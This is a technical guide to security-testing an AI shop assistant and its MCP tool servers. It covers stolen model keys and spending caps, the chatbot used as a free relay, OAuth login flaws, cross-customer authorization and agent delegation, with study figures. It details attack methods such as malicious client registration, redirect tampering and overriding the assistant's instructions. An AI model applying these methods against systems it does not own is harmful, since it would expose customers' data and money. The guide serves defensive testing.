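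Other fields affect the price too. The tester asks for the longest possible answer, and for several answers at once, to see whether the gateway imposes its own limits.

The gateway software also has flaws of its own. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers exploited a critical flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, within five days of its disclosure. If the shop installed updates once a month, it would probably still be running the flawed version when such attacks began. The tester records the gateway's version and how long the last few security updates took to reach the live system.

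Requests can also go to the wrong place. In one of Google's cases, an attacker registered a web domain resembling one of the victim's internal hosts and used it to channel the company's AI access to a reseller. Developers can also misdirect requests themselves by using a "free" model endpoint to save money. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy endpoint that someone had added to a pool of free ones. It received a stranger's real coding session, including file contents and a list of tools. The tester therefore checks model addresses against the inventory character by character.

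### The product as an open relay

The shop lets people ask about deliveries without logging in, so anyone can send text to its model. Google treats using customer-support chatbots for unrelated work, such as writing code, as low-level theft. The loss depends on how much one visitor can use the model.

The tester asks the assistant several times for unrelated work, such as translating a long document, and then uses a script to check the limits on message length, answer length and requests per visitor. The script should also clear its cookies, since deleting a cookie removes any limit tied to it.

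This fault is most serious in hosts that accept the whole conversation from the browser, including the instructions to the model. If the tester can replace "help customers with their orders" with other instructions, the shop is giving visitors free use of a general-purpose model. The host should keep its instructions on the server and ignore any that a visitor supplies.

### Spending caps and rate limits

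The Jet Night case shows how fast a control must act. Half a million calls in eight hours is at least 17 calls a second. The total of nearly $1 million works out to about $2 a call, or roughly $35 a second. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports costs reaching six figures "in six minutes", but at the average rate in the Jet Night case, reaching $100,000 would take about 48 minutes.

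| Control | When use stops | Approximate loss at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| $500 cap, enforced at once | After about 250 calls, or 14 seconds | $500 |
| $500 cap with a spending count that runs ten minutes late | After about ten minutes | $21,000 |
| Alert that someone acts on after an hour | After an hour | $125,000 |
| No control | After eight hours | $1 million |

Whether a budget setting blocks use or only sends an email therefore makes an enormous difference. Digital Matters' *AI API Spending Limits* (2026), a guide to the settings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, covers hard caps and alerts separately. Names like "budget" and "limit" don't settle which one the shop has, so the tester tries it:

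1. Create a separate project with its own key and set the control to $5.
2. Send small paid requests at a steady rate until the provider refuses them or the charges reach $10.
3. Record the charges at the first refusal, and the time at which an alert reached a person.
4. If nothing stopped the requests, wait an hour and send another. A refusal now means that the cap works but the count is late. If the request succeeds, the tester reports the control as an alert.
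5. Try to raise or remove the limit with the product's own key.

To estimate how far spending could exceed a late cap during a real theft, the tester multiplies the measured delay by the fastest rate of spending the account permits. The estimate is needed because a test that spends slowly cannot show the full overshoot.

Even with a rate limit, a thief can run up a large bill. Suppose the shop never needs more than two calls a second and sets the limit at four. At $2 a call, a thief could spend about $230,000 in eight hours. The limit may also apply to each account separately. One of the intruders Google describes kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around such a limit. To check for this, the tester reaches the limit with one test key and then switches to a second. If the second works, the shop also needs a limit for the whole project.

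A spending cap can also let anyone who uses up the budget take the shop's assistant offline for real customers. Separate budgets for visitors and logged-in customers would limit the damage. The tester should check that customers get a way to contact a person when the money runs out. A self-hosted model has no provider's bill to cap, so its owner must limit requests and processing time on the server.

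### Alerts and revocation

Google advises companies to monitor both spending and changes to their model accounts, and to treat any service switched on without permission as a critical event. The tester creates a key and switches on an unused model in the test project. The tester then times how long each alert takes to reach someone who can act, and fails any alert that goes to a mailbox nobody reads at weekends.

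To measure how long revocation takes, the tester sends a small request every second with a test key while the owner revokes it, and notes when the refusals start. At the Jet Night rate, a key that keeps working for five more minutes costs about $10,000. The person who would be on duty at night should revoke the key, since finding the right page and permissions often takes longer than the provider takes to disable it. The test also shows whether the assistant keeps working with a replacement key.

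Revoking a stolen key may not end the theft, because the thief may have used it to create others. TechRadar quotes Google's account of a group that tried to do this with its stolen access and ran up more than $100,000 in charges. To check for this, the tester uses the first test key's permissions to create a second key, if the system allows it, then revokes the first and tries the second. Some temporary cloud credentials can also keep working until they expire, even after the key is revoked. The owner needs a way to block these too. Otherwise, the revocation time has to include the longest lifetime the role allows.

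## Testing how agents log in to remote tool servers

The shop's host uses one key for the model provider, but a remote MCP server may need a separate login for every customer. For example, the shop might let customers connect their own desktop assistants to its order-lookup server at `https://orders.example.com/mcp`. The server can also fetch parcel tracking from a delivery company, where customer A has an account. A's assistant has never contacted the shop before, and A shouldn't have to give the assistant a password. OAuth handles the assistant's login to the shop's server and the server's login to the delivery company through a series of messages, which an attacker can try to redirect or reuse.

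Three programs take part. The client, which runs inside A's assistant, requests a token. The authorization server logs A in, asks for consent and issues the token. The MCP server checks the token and carries out the call. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer. The shop may run both servers on one machine, but the tester checks them separately because they make separate decisions.

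### The login sequence

A first connection takes up to seven steps:

1. A's client sends the order server a request with no token. The server returns 401, and the client finds a metadata file that names the shop's authorization server. It then reads the authorization server's own metadata to learn where to send A and which features the server supports.
2. The client gets a client ID, and the authorization server learns the client's redirect addresses, which are the places it may send A's browser after the login.
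3. The client opens A's browser at the authorization server. A logs in and approves the access described on the page.
4. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived authorization code.
5. The client sends the code straight to the authorization server and receives an access token.
6. The client repeats its original request with the token, and the order server checks it.
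7. To fetch tracking, the order server starts a second OAuth login with the delivery company. This time the order server is the client.

Each step of a login links items that must stay linked. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces most login flaws to a break in one of these links.

| Step | What must stay bound together | What an attacker gains if the link breaks |
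|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The MCP server and its authorization server | A's client starts the login in the wrong place |
| Registration | The client ID and its redirect addresses | The authorization server sends A's code to the attacker |
| Consent | A's approval and the client that will receive access | A approves a stranger's program |
| Return of the code | The response, the client's original request and the authorization server | A's client accepts the attacker's code, or sends A's code to the attacker |
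| Token exchange | The code and the client that started the login | A stolen code becomes a token |
| Use of the token | The token and the MCP server it is for | A token from another service opens A's orders |
| Onward login | A's login at the shop and A's account with the delivery company | The attacker's client reaches A's delivery account |

### Testing discovery

The tester sends the order server a `tools/list` request and a `tools/call` request, each without a token, because a server may require a token for one and not the other. The owner can decide whether strangers may see the tool list, but the server fails the test if it returns an order.

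Many servers use a fixed token or an API key instead of OAuth. The wrong-credential tests for model endpoints work here too, with an empty token and a few obvious guesses added. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that fixed tokens were often empty or predictable in the cases that led to security advisories.

Discovery can also put the client at risk when the shop's own host connects to servers that other people run. The client fetches addresses that the MCP server supplies, so a malicious server can list an address inside the shop's network and make the host request it. This attack is called server-side request forgery. On many cloud machines, a request to one internal address returns the machine's cloud credentials.

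To test for this, the tester runs a fake MCP server whose metadata points to a harmless listener on a private test address, then repeats the test with a public address that redirects to the listener. The host fails if the listener receives a request in either test. The Model Context Protocol security guide also requires clients to reject login addresses that begin with `javascript:` or `file:`, so the tester supplies one of each and checks that the host opens neither.

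### Testing client registration

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes three ways for a client to get an ID. With pre-registration, the client's developer arranges an ID with the authorization server beforehand. With a client ID metadata document, the ID is the web address of a file where the developer publishes the client's name and redirect addresses. The authorization server reads that file during login. With dynamic client registration, the client posts the same details to a registration address and receives an ID immediately.

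Dynamic registration lets an assistant connect to a server that its developer has never heard of. It also lets an attacker register a client called "Order Helper" with a redirect address on their own site, then send a shop's customer a login link containing the new client ID. The link leads to the shop's real login page. If the customer approves, the authorization server sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token that can read the customer's orders.

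Without logging in, the tester tries to register a client with a redirect address on a domain the tester controls. If the authorization server accepts it, the tester opens the login link as A and examines the consent page, which should show the client's name and the site that will receive the code. Accepting the registration does not by itself give anyone access, since A still has to approve. A service open to any web-based assistant must accept new addresses. But if the shop supports only a few assistants, it should accept only their addresses, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

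The tester also starts a login with an unregistered client ID. The authorization server should refuse the request before showing a consent page.

Metadata documents make impersonation harder, because only someone who controls a web domain can publish a document there. They don't prove that a client is honest, since an attacker can publish one on their own domain. The tester publishes a document whose stated `client_id` differs slightly from its real address, and then requests a redirect address that the document doesn't list. The authorization server must refuse both. The server fetches an address that a stranger supplied, so the tester also repeats the private-address test on the server.

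Neither method protects a client that receives its code at `localhost`, the user's own machine. Another program on that machine may be able to listen there and use the real assistant's client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorization server to display the redirect hostname clearly and recommends an extra warning when a client uses only `localhost`.

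### PKCE and redirect addresses

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes an intercepted code useless to anyone except the client that started the login. The client generates a long random string, called the verifier, and keeps it. With the login request it sends only a challenge:

`challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))`

The client later sends the verifier along with the code. The authorization server repeats the calculation and issues a token only if the result matches the challenge. In this method, called S256, someone who has seen the challenge cannot work out the verifier from it. In the weaker `plain` method, the challenge is the verifier, so anyone who sees the login request can complete the exchange.

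The tester completes one normal login, then repeats it with one change at a time.

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Remove the challenge | The authorization server refuses the login |
| Change the method from S256 to `plain` | The authorization server refuses the login |
| Send the wrong verifier with the code | No token |
| Exchange the same code twice | No token the second time |
| Replace the redirect address with one on another domain | Refusal, with no code sent to either address |
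| Add a folder to the redirect address, or write its IP address as one decimal number | Refusal, with no code sent |

The redirect address must match the registered one exactly, except that OAuth allows the port number to differ when a desktop program receives the code on the user's own machine.

PKCE helps when the user's own client starts the login and someone else intercepts the code. It offers no protection when the attacker writes the login link, because the attacker can then choose the verifier too. Zhou and colleagues describe a document-editing server that accepted a changed redirect address and allowed logins without PKCE. In their attack, they changed the address and removed the challenge. An exact check on the redirect address would have stopped this attack. Requiring PKCE probably would not have, because an attacker could have inserted their own challenge, although the researchers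 present the missing PKCE check as the reason the stolen code was enough.

### The state value and the issuer

An attacker can also try to give A's client a code for the attacker's own account. If the client accepts it, A's assistant will work in that account, and the attacker can read anything A saves there. To prevent this, the client puts a random state value in its login request and accepts only a response containing the same value. The tester returns one response without the state and another with it changed, and the client should discard both. The tester also compares the values from several logins, because a fixed or predictable state gives little protection.

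A client that uses several authorization servers is also exposed to mix-up attacks, in which someone who controls one of those servers gets the client to send it a code that a legitimate server issued. Clients can detect this by checking `iss`, a field in the login response that names the server that issued the response. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules, the client saves the expected name before opening the browser and compares it with any `iss` it receives. The two must match character for character, so an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch.

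If `iss` is missing, the client must reject the response only when the authorization server's metadata says the server includes the field. Otherwise the login may continue. The tester runs a fake authorization server and tries all the combinations:

| Metadata promises `iss` | `iss` in the response | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | The login continues |
| Yes | Wrong | The client keeps the code |
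| Yes | Missing | The client keeps the code |
| No | Correct | The login continues |
| No | Wrong | The client keeps the code |
| No | Missing | The login continues |

The tester also sends an error message with the wrong `iss`. The client must not display or act on it, because an attacker could have written it.

### Tokens for another server

A genuine token may have been issued for a server other than the order server. Suppose the shop's product-review server uses the same authorization server. An attacker who takes over the review server can collect the tokens that customers send to it and try them on the order server.

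To prevent this, the client names the intended MCP server in a `resource` field, in both the login request and the request that exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server then issues a token with that server as its audience, meaning the service that may accept it. The order server must reject tokens issued for any other service.

The tester gets a token for the review server, confirms that it works there, and sends it to the order server. The order server should return a 401 error.

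Clients must send the `resource` field, but some authorization servers ignore it. The resulting token may not specify an audience, and the order server then needs another way to confirm that the token is meant for it. If the tester can read the token's contents, they should report whether an audience is specified. Without that information, readers can't rule out that a refusal came from some unrelated difference between the two tokens.

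A client may also receive a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without asking A to log in again. Desktop assistants can't reliably keep a permanent secret, so the authorization server must issue them a new refresh token each time they use one. The tester renews the access token, then checks that the server rejects the old refresh token.

### The onward login

When the order server requests tracking from the delivery company, it must use a token that the delivery company's authorization server issued for that purpose. Forwarding the token from A's client is a fault called token passthrough. It makes the delivery company's logs misleading and lets someone with a stolen token use the order server as a relay. The tester replaces the delivery company with a dummy service, requests tracking as A and checks that the token that arrives differs from the one A's client sent.

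The onward login can also produce the narrower kind of confused deputy described in the MCP security guide, in which an attacker benefits from consent that A gave to a different client. This could happen if the shop relied on the delivery company's consent page and had none of its own. The order server would use the same client ID with the delivery company for every assistant. After A approves that ID once, the delivery company may save a cookie in A's browser and skip the consent page next time.

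An attacker could then use dynamic registration to add a new client at the shop and send A a login link. When A clicks it, the delivery company finds the cookie and doesn't prompt A. The shop completes the login and sends the attacker a code, which the attacker exchanges for access to A's account.

To test for this, the tester completes a normal login as A, registers a second client and opens its login link in the same browser. The shop must show its own consent page that names the new client, lists the permissions it requests from the delivery company and shows where the code will go. The tester also checks the browser's cookies before clicking "approve". If the server has already saved the cookie it uses to check the state value, an attacker may be able to skip the consent page.

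Some servers put the client's redirect address in the state value they send through the browser when passing a user to another login service. Zhou and colleagues found a server for managing database projects that accepted this address without checking whether it had been changed. An attacker could decode the state, insert their own address and receive the victim's authorization code. The tester makes the same change using test accounts and checks that the server rejects it. A safer design uses a random state value and stores the redirect address on the server.

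PKCE must also cover the server's login to the delivery company. The tester checks that the server's request includes a code challenge, because a server can require PKCE from its clients but omit it from its own requests.

### How the login rules changed

A tester needs to know which version of MCP a product follows, because the login rules have changed in four revisions since the protocol's release. The November 2024 core specification did not yet include authentication or authorization (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The March 2025 version introduced OAuth, required PKCE for all clients, recommended dynamic registration and allowed an MCP server to issue its own tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

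Under the June 2025 revision, MCP servers check tokens but no longer have to issue them or handle user logins, which are left to authorization servers (Parecki, 2025). The rules still allowed both roles to share a machine. They also banned token passthrough and required MCP servers to check each token's audience (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The new `resource` field was meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

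The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made metadata documents the preferred choice for clients and servers with no prior relationship, and reduced dynamic registration to an option. The March rules already required PKCE, although Dissanayaka dates that requirement to the November revision. The November revision instructed clients to check that the authorization server supports PKCE and to use S256 whenever they can.

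The July 2026 changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) added the `iss` check and deprecated dynamic registration. Deprecated features remain in the specification for at least twelve months, so the specification allows servers to offer dynamic registration until at least July 2027.

| Revision | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No protocol rules on logins, so the tester uses the owner's |
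| March 2025 | Adds tests of PKCE, redirect addresses, token expiry and open registration |
| June 2025 | Adds tests of discovery metadata, token audience and passthrough |
| November 2025 | Adds tests of metadata documents, and of whether a client stops when the authorization server doesn't advertise PKCE. The header that points to the metadata becomes optional, so its absence is a fault only if the metadata is also missing from the standard address |
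| July 2026 | Adds the `iss` tests, and a test that the client doesn't send one authorization server's saved credentials to another. Removes tests of protocol sessions, which now apply only to older servers |

Servers on the July 2026 version of MCP must answer a `server/discover` request with the versions they support. Testers can start with that answer, but it doesn't show that the server's login follows the rules for that version. The authorization server may be a separate product that wasn't designed for MCP, and authorization is optional in every revision.

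### How often these flaws occur

Zhou and colleagues published the most detailed measurement of these logins in May 2026. They searched for remote MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The searches returned 28,715 candidates, of which 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of those by hand and found one mistake.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or an API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. However, one was an internal customer-records system that let anyone query more than 5,000 entries, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

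The researchers tested the logins of only 119 servers. They started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand with the rest would have taken too long. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, 573 that they couldn't test, and 7 that returned a response without user action.

The researchers connected to the servers using VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a program for intercepting web requests. Their software first assembled the messages into complete logins, using the state value to match each request to its response and the code to match the response to the token exchange. It also separated logins to the MCP server from onward logins, because a missing challenge in one might otherwise have looked like a fault in the other.

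Next, passive checks examined the recorded traffic without sending new requests. Active checks then sent altered requests, such as a login with its PKCE challenge removed. The researchers confirmed the alerts by hand and inspected the consent pages in a browser.

| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 (95.8%) | Active |
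| The server allows logins without PKCE, or with `plain` | 81 (68.1%) | Passive and active |
| The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 (60.5%) | In the browser |
| The server accepts a changed redirect address | 28 (23.5%) | Active |
| The server accepts an unregistered client ID | 12 (10.1%) | Active |
| The MCP login uses PKCE but the onward login doesn't | 12 (10.1%) | Passive |
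| The server accepts a changed redirect address inside the onward state value | 7 (5.9%) | Active |
| A code works more than once | 6 (5.0%) | Active |
| The state value is missing or predictable | 3 (2.5%) | Passive |

Every server had at least one flaw, and the paper reports 325 confirmed flaws in total. The counts for the nine types add up to 335, so at least one published number is wrong, but the gap is too small to change the overall result.

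The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them, a precision of about 85.8%. All 54 false alarms involved four types of flaw: changed redirect addresses (25), unregistered client IDs (18), PKCE missing from the onward login (7) and weak state values (4). According to the table, those four types produced only 55 confirmed flaws, so roughly half of their alerts were wrong. Most of the false alarms occurred because the software stopped following redirects after five steps and missed refusals that came later. A tester who uses similar software should follow the whole redirect chain before reporting one of these flaws.

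Recall is the share of real flaws that the software found. The paper gives 325/326, or 99.7%, because the researchers knew of one flaw that the software had missed, on a server that used an unusual name for a PKCE field. The calculation leaves out any flaw that both the software and the reviewers missed. If there were 50 such flaws, the true recall would be 325/376, or about 86%. Measuring recall properly would require servers with a known set of flaws.

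The finding that every server had a flaw also depends on which servers the researchers could test. The 119 they tested are only 4.9% of the 2,428 OAuth servers, and all of them support dynamic registration, which the most common flaw requires. Of the 573 they couldn't test, 316 had strict corporate access controls and may well have had more secure logins. The results are a good guide to what to test first on a public server with open registration, but they don't show how many of all OAuth servers have a flaw.

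Weak PKCE checks are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers, in which attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of those that supported it. The 68.1% among MCP servers is higher, but the two studies used different sampling methods.

### Three figures on missing authentication

Three figures from 2026 are easy to confuse.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
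|---|---|---|
| 40.55% (3,233 of 7,973) | Zhou and colleagues | Live servers that expose tools with no authentication |
| 91.8% (380 of 414) | Padilla | Audited servers without OAuth, including those that use a fixed token or an API key |
| 22.8% (106 of 464) | Padilla | Servers in the scan of 21 July that accept a tool call with no credential |

In the discussion, Padilla wrongly calls the 91.8% figure the rate of "unauthenticated servers", though some of those servers require a key. The matching figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines servers with no authentication and those with a fixed token or key.

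The remaining gap probably comes largely from how Padilla chose the servers. The audit excluded any server that responded to the first request with an authentication error. An OAuth server that follows the MCP rules returns that error when a request has no token, so the audit left out many of the servers most likely to use OAuth.

The 40.55% and 22.8% figures measure more similar things, but they don't show that servers became safer between May and July. The researchers searched different sources and applied different tests. Padilla counted servers that accept a tool call without a credential, while Zhou and colleagues classified servers mainly by their response to an opening handshake. A server that completes the handshake with anyone but requires a credential for each tool call could count as open in Zhou and colleagues' study and protected in Padilla's.

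## Testing authorization on every tool call

A product can pass every login test and still let customer A read customer B's order, because a valid token doesn't establish that A may see it. The Model Context Protocol's *security considerations* tell servers to validate each token and ensure that "no data is returned to unauthorized parties". Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) objects that this rule concerns tokens issued for the wrong server and doesn't limit users to their own records. That reading is a little harsh, since A is an unauthorized party for B's order, but the rule doesn't specify what developers should check.

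*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy using a set R of permitted pairs. The fault occurs when R contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource), and the agent uses its own permission. In the paper's example, an employee who can't access the salary database makes a request to an agent that can. A tester can use this definition to choose calls for resources that the agent can access but the user can't. If the order server's database account couldn't read order 1042, a refusal wouldn't show whether the server had checked A.

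### Three kinds of server

To find out which of the three authorization patterns the shop's order server follows, the tester restarts it with empty caches and makes four calls in order.

| Call | Never checks | Checks once | Checks each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no login requests A's order 1041 | Returns it | Asks for a login | Refuses |
| A logs in and requests order 1041 | Returns it | Returns it | Returns it |
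| The stranger repeats the request | Returns it | Returns it, using A's login | Refuses |
| B logs in and requests order 1041 | Returns it | Returns it | Refuses |

A tester who stopped after the first call would pass a server that checks authorization only once. Huang and colleagues found real servers with this fault and others that never check at all. One Git server ran commands for any caller, and an attacker could change Git's settings to make it run other programs. A Slack server logged in at startup with a powerful token and used that token for every call.

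A live server may also run as several copies. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) explains that remote servers can now run behind a simple load balancer, which sends each request to the next copy. A login cached in one copy's memory may not affect the others, so the tester repeats the last two calls until every copy has answered.

### Calling the tool without the model

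The tester then works through the access matrix, sending each call straight to the server with each caller's token. This is the main part of the request for B's order, sent as A:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: orders.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <customer A's token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: lookup_order

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 1042}}}
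```

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the two `Mcp-` headers as new requirements, along with a protocol version and client capabilities in a field called `_meta`. A request that lacks any of these may fail because of its format, and a tester could mistake that failure for an authorization refusal. To rule this out, the tester can request A's own order in the same format, which should succeed.

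The headers also require a new test, because a gateway may authorize a call based on the header while the server acts on the body. The tester puts `lookup_order` in the header and the refund tool in the body, and the server should reject the mismatched request.

An ownership check often runs inside the tool's code, so a refused call may still return HTTP 200 with an error message in the body. The tester therefore searches the body for the phrase planted in B's record instead of relying on the status code. For a refund, the tester also checks the payment company's test account, because a tool can issue the refund and then return an error.

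If a call returns a 403 for a missing scope, the tester should also check whether A can obtain that scope. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, the server should name the scope that the call requires, and the client may then request a new token that includes it. The tester makes that request as A. If the authorization server grants a customer the refund scope, A can repeat the call with the new token and pass the scope check.

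### When customer A asks for customer B's order

Suppose the tester gets these results:

| Request | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call as A for order 1041 | A's order | The tool works |
| Direct call as A for order 1042 | B's order, with the planted phrase | The server doesn't check ownership |
| Chat as A, asking for order 1042 | The assistant declines, and the log shows no tool call | The model declined, so this request didn't test the server |

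The shop fails the test even though its model refused. A can send the second request from a desktop assistant, without involving the shop's model. The model's refusal isn't reliable in the chat either. If it declined 99% of such requests, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A new model or a reworded instruction could also change the refusal rate.

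The repair belongs in the server's query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE order_id = 1042
  AND customer_id = <ID from the verified token>;
```

After the change, the tester repeats all three requests. Order 1041 must still come back. If the shop's host sends the same token for every customer, the developers must change the host first.

### Log entries that prove whose authority a call used

| Log entry | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
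|---|---|---|
| User ID and chat session | Host | Who made the original request |
| Issuer, subject (the user's ID) and client ID from the verified token | MCP server | Whose authority the server accepted |
| Tool, record number, decision and the rule applied | MCP server | Whether a check ran, and its result |
| Database account, user ID passed by the server, records returned | Database | Whose authority the final step used, and what data left |

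The tester needs all four for the same call. If the database log contains only the shared account, the tester can prove that someone received order 1042 but not who.

The July 2026 version of MCP describes how to pass a trace ID, `traceparent`, so that logs from different programs can be matched. But the caller supplies it, so it can't prove identity. To check that the server doesn't use the trace ID to identify the caller, the tester sends a call with A's token and a trace ID copied from one of B's requests. The log must attribute the call to A.

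Logs used as evidence needn't contain customers' data. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), which tested separation between customers in a working deployment, kept only yes-or-no results, timings and symbols in place of customer names.

### Changing record and tenant identifiers

Order numbers are only one way to request someone else's data. The tester also tries B's email address and customer number, a list containing both 1041 and 1042, and a search with the customer field left blank. A server may check a single order number correctly but return everything for the blank search.

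The same test applies to tenants, which are organisations that share one system but must not see each other's data. Suppose a software company runs the order server for several shops, and the lookup tool accepts a `tenant_id`. The model fills in that field, so its value depends on the conversation. The server must use the caller's verified token to determine which tenants are permitted, and reject requests for any others.

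*The Stochastic Deputy* reports querying every approved tenant table, including empty ones, with a real user's permissions. No query returned data from a tenant outside the user's grant. A user with no permissions got no rows, and a user with unrelated permissions got only the rows those permissions covered. The last result matters most, because a server that always returned nothing would have passed the other two tests. The researchers also sent a request that asserted an identity only in a forwarding header, which a gateway normally adds, and the server rejected it with a 401. They then searched the code and found no tool that reached the database by another route.

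Data can also leak between tenants even when the authorization check works correctly. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists shared conversation context, caches, reused processes and logs as possible routes. The July 2026 rules require servers to mark tool lists and some other results as "public" or "private", which controls whether a shared gateway may cache them. To test this, the tester reads a private document as A and then requests it as B through the same gateway. B must not receive A's copy, even if the request never reaches the server.

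### Switching users in a live session

Servers on older versions of MCP may keep a session for each client. The tester opens a session as A, then sends a call with A's session ID and B's token.

MCP's own Python software kit failed this test. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, affected servers matched requests to sessions by session ID alone, without checking that the user making the request had opened the session. The IDs were random, so an attacker had to obtain one, for example from a log. MITRE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation as of 16 July. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026) places a flaw in the Ruby kit in the same class.

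With one of the Python kit's two connection methods, the answer to B's request goes to A. B sees nothing, which looks like a refusal, so the tester watches both connections. Version 1.27.2 fixes this by giving B the same 404 response as for an unknown session. If many users share one OAuth client, though, the fixed version can tell them apart only when the server's token check also records the user's ID. The tester therefore runs the test both with two users of the same client and with two different clients.

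The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls issues a handle, such as the ID of a half-finished return, and the client sends it back as an ordinary input. The protocol's security guide says servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. To test this, the tester starts a return as user A, then tries to read and submit it as user B.

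Now that MCP has dropped sessions, the fix that Huang and colleagues propose is also outdated, because it relies on the protocol's old opening handshake to create a session for each caller. Their sample code has another weakness, since it compares a stored client ID with a name the connecting client supplies. Unless something else verifies that name, another caller who knows it could use it.

### Revoking access and calling again

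The owner makes three changes, one at a time, and the tester times each one the same way as the revocation of a model key.

| Change | Call that should stop working |
|---|---|
| Revoke A's token | A's order lookup |
| Move the support worker to a job without refund rights | A refund in the payment company's test mode |
| Disconnect A's account at the delivery company | Parcel tracking for A |

Some delay is normal because many servers check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so they keep accepting the token after the owner revokes it. The delay can then last for the rest of the token's lifetime, and the owner should decide whether it is acceptable for a former support worker to be able to issue refunds for another hour. The second change often exposes a separate fault, in which the server relies on the scopes in an old token and never looks up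 the worker's current job. The tester also restarts the server and repeats the call, because a login saved to disk can survive the restart.

### Background jobs

Some calls take too long to answer immediately. If A requests an export of ten years of orders, the server can return a task ID, which A's client uses to collect the result later. *Tasks*, the Model Context Protocol extension that defines these jobs, specifies that the server should answer according to the task's status, but it includes no step for checking who is asking.

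Mindgard found that a design document required servers to check permission on every task request, but the published extension omits that requirement. The project's own test suite had excluded it because a test of messages alone can't observe the check. A server can therefore follow the extension exactly and still give one caller's export to another. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that tasks also lost their natural link to a caller when MCP dropped sessions.

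The tester starts the export as A, then uses its task ID as B in four requests:

| Request | What B gains if it works |
|---|---|
| `tasks/get` | A's finished export |
| `tasks/update` | The ability to answer a question the job asked A |
| `tasks/cancel` | The ability to cancel A's job |
| `subscriptions/listen` | A's export, sent as soon as it is ready |

GitLab's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) describes a real case of this fault. In an earlier, experimental form of tasks in the Python kit, any client could read and cancel other clients' jobs. The flaw was introduced in version 1.23.0 and fixed in 1.27.2.

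Task IDs are supposed to be hard to guess, but they don't stay secret, because clients must copy the ID into the `Mcp-Name` header so that load balancers can route the request, and load balancers often log headers. The tester searches those logs for A's task ID. B should also get the same error for A's task ID as for a made-up ID, or B could use the difference to find real tasks.

Revocation needs its own test because nothing in the extension links a task's lifetime to the login that started it. The tester starts a slow task as A, has the owner revoke A's access, and tries to collect the result. Cancelling the task isn't a substitute for revocation, since the server must acknowledge the cancellation request but doesn't have to stop the work.

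### Agents acting for other agents

When an assistant passes part of a job to another agent, the limits on that job can be lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent summarise invoices. The agent reads a message that requests a payment and passes the request to a finance agent without including the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

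Suppose the shop adds a separate refunds agent. The tester sends it a refund request from the assistant, first on behalf of the support worker and then on behalf of A. Only the first should succeed. If both do, the refunds agent is probably checking the assistant's identity and ignoring the user's. The tester then sends a refund request as part of a read-only job for a support worker. This request should fail even though the worker normally has refund rights. The log needs to identify the user and each agent that handled the request.

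### How often servers fail to check the caller

Huang and colleagues got the 46.4% figure in their March 2026 study by running MCPAuthChecker, a three-phase program, on public server projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

The program first finds the points where a `tools/call` request starts to run code. Developers connect tools to code in many ways, and some servers build their tool lists only while running, so the program recognises seven patterns.

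From each point, it follows the function calls to sensitive operations, such as running commands, changing files or sending network requests. Along each path it looks for an authorization check. It records whether the check happens at startup or on every call, and whether the result depends on the caller.

Code alone often doesn't show whose login a server will use. When a code path contains a check whose effect is unclear, the program starts the server and makes the call through a proxy. If the operation succeeds with no refusal or login prompt, the program classifies the stored authorization as sufficient. But a correct server would also accept a returning caller, so a tester who copies this method should make the second call as a different user.

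The 2,846 servers that the program classed as insecure had these faults:

| Fault | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
| Checks at run time that rely on stored state or cover only some calls | 1,639 |

The rows add up to more than 2,846 because a server can have more than one fault. The study classed 2,554 of the 6,137 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those 737, the insecure share rises to 52.7%. Popular projects were no safer. Of the 66 classified projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 43 were insecure.

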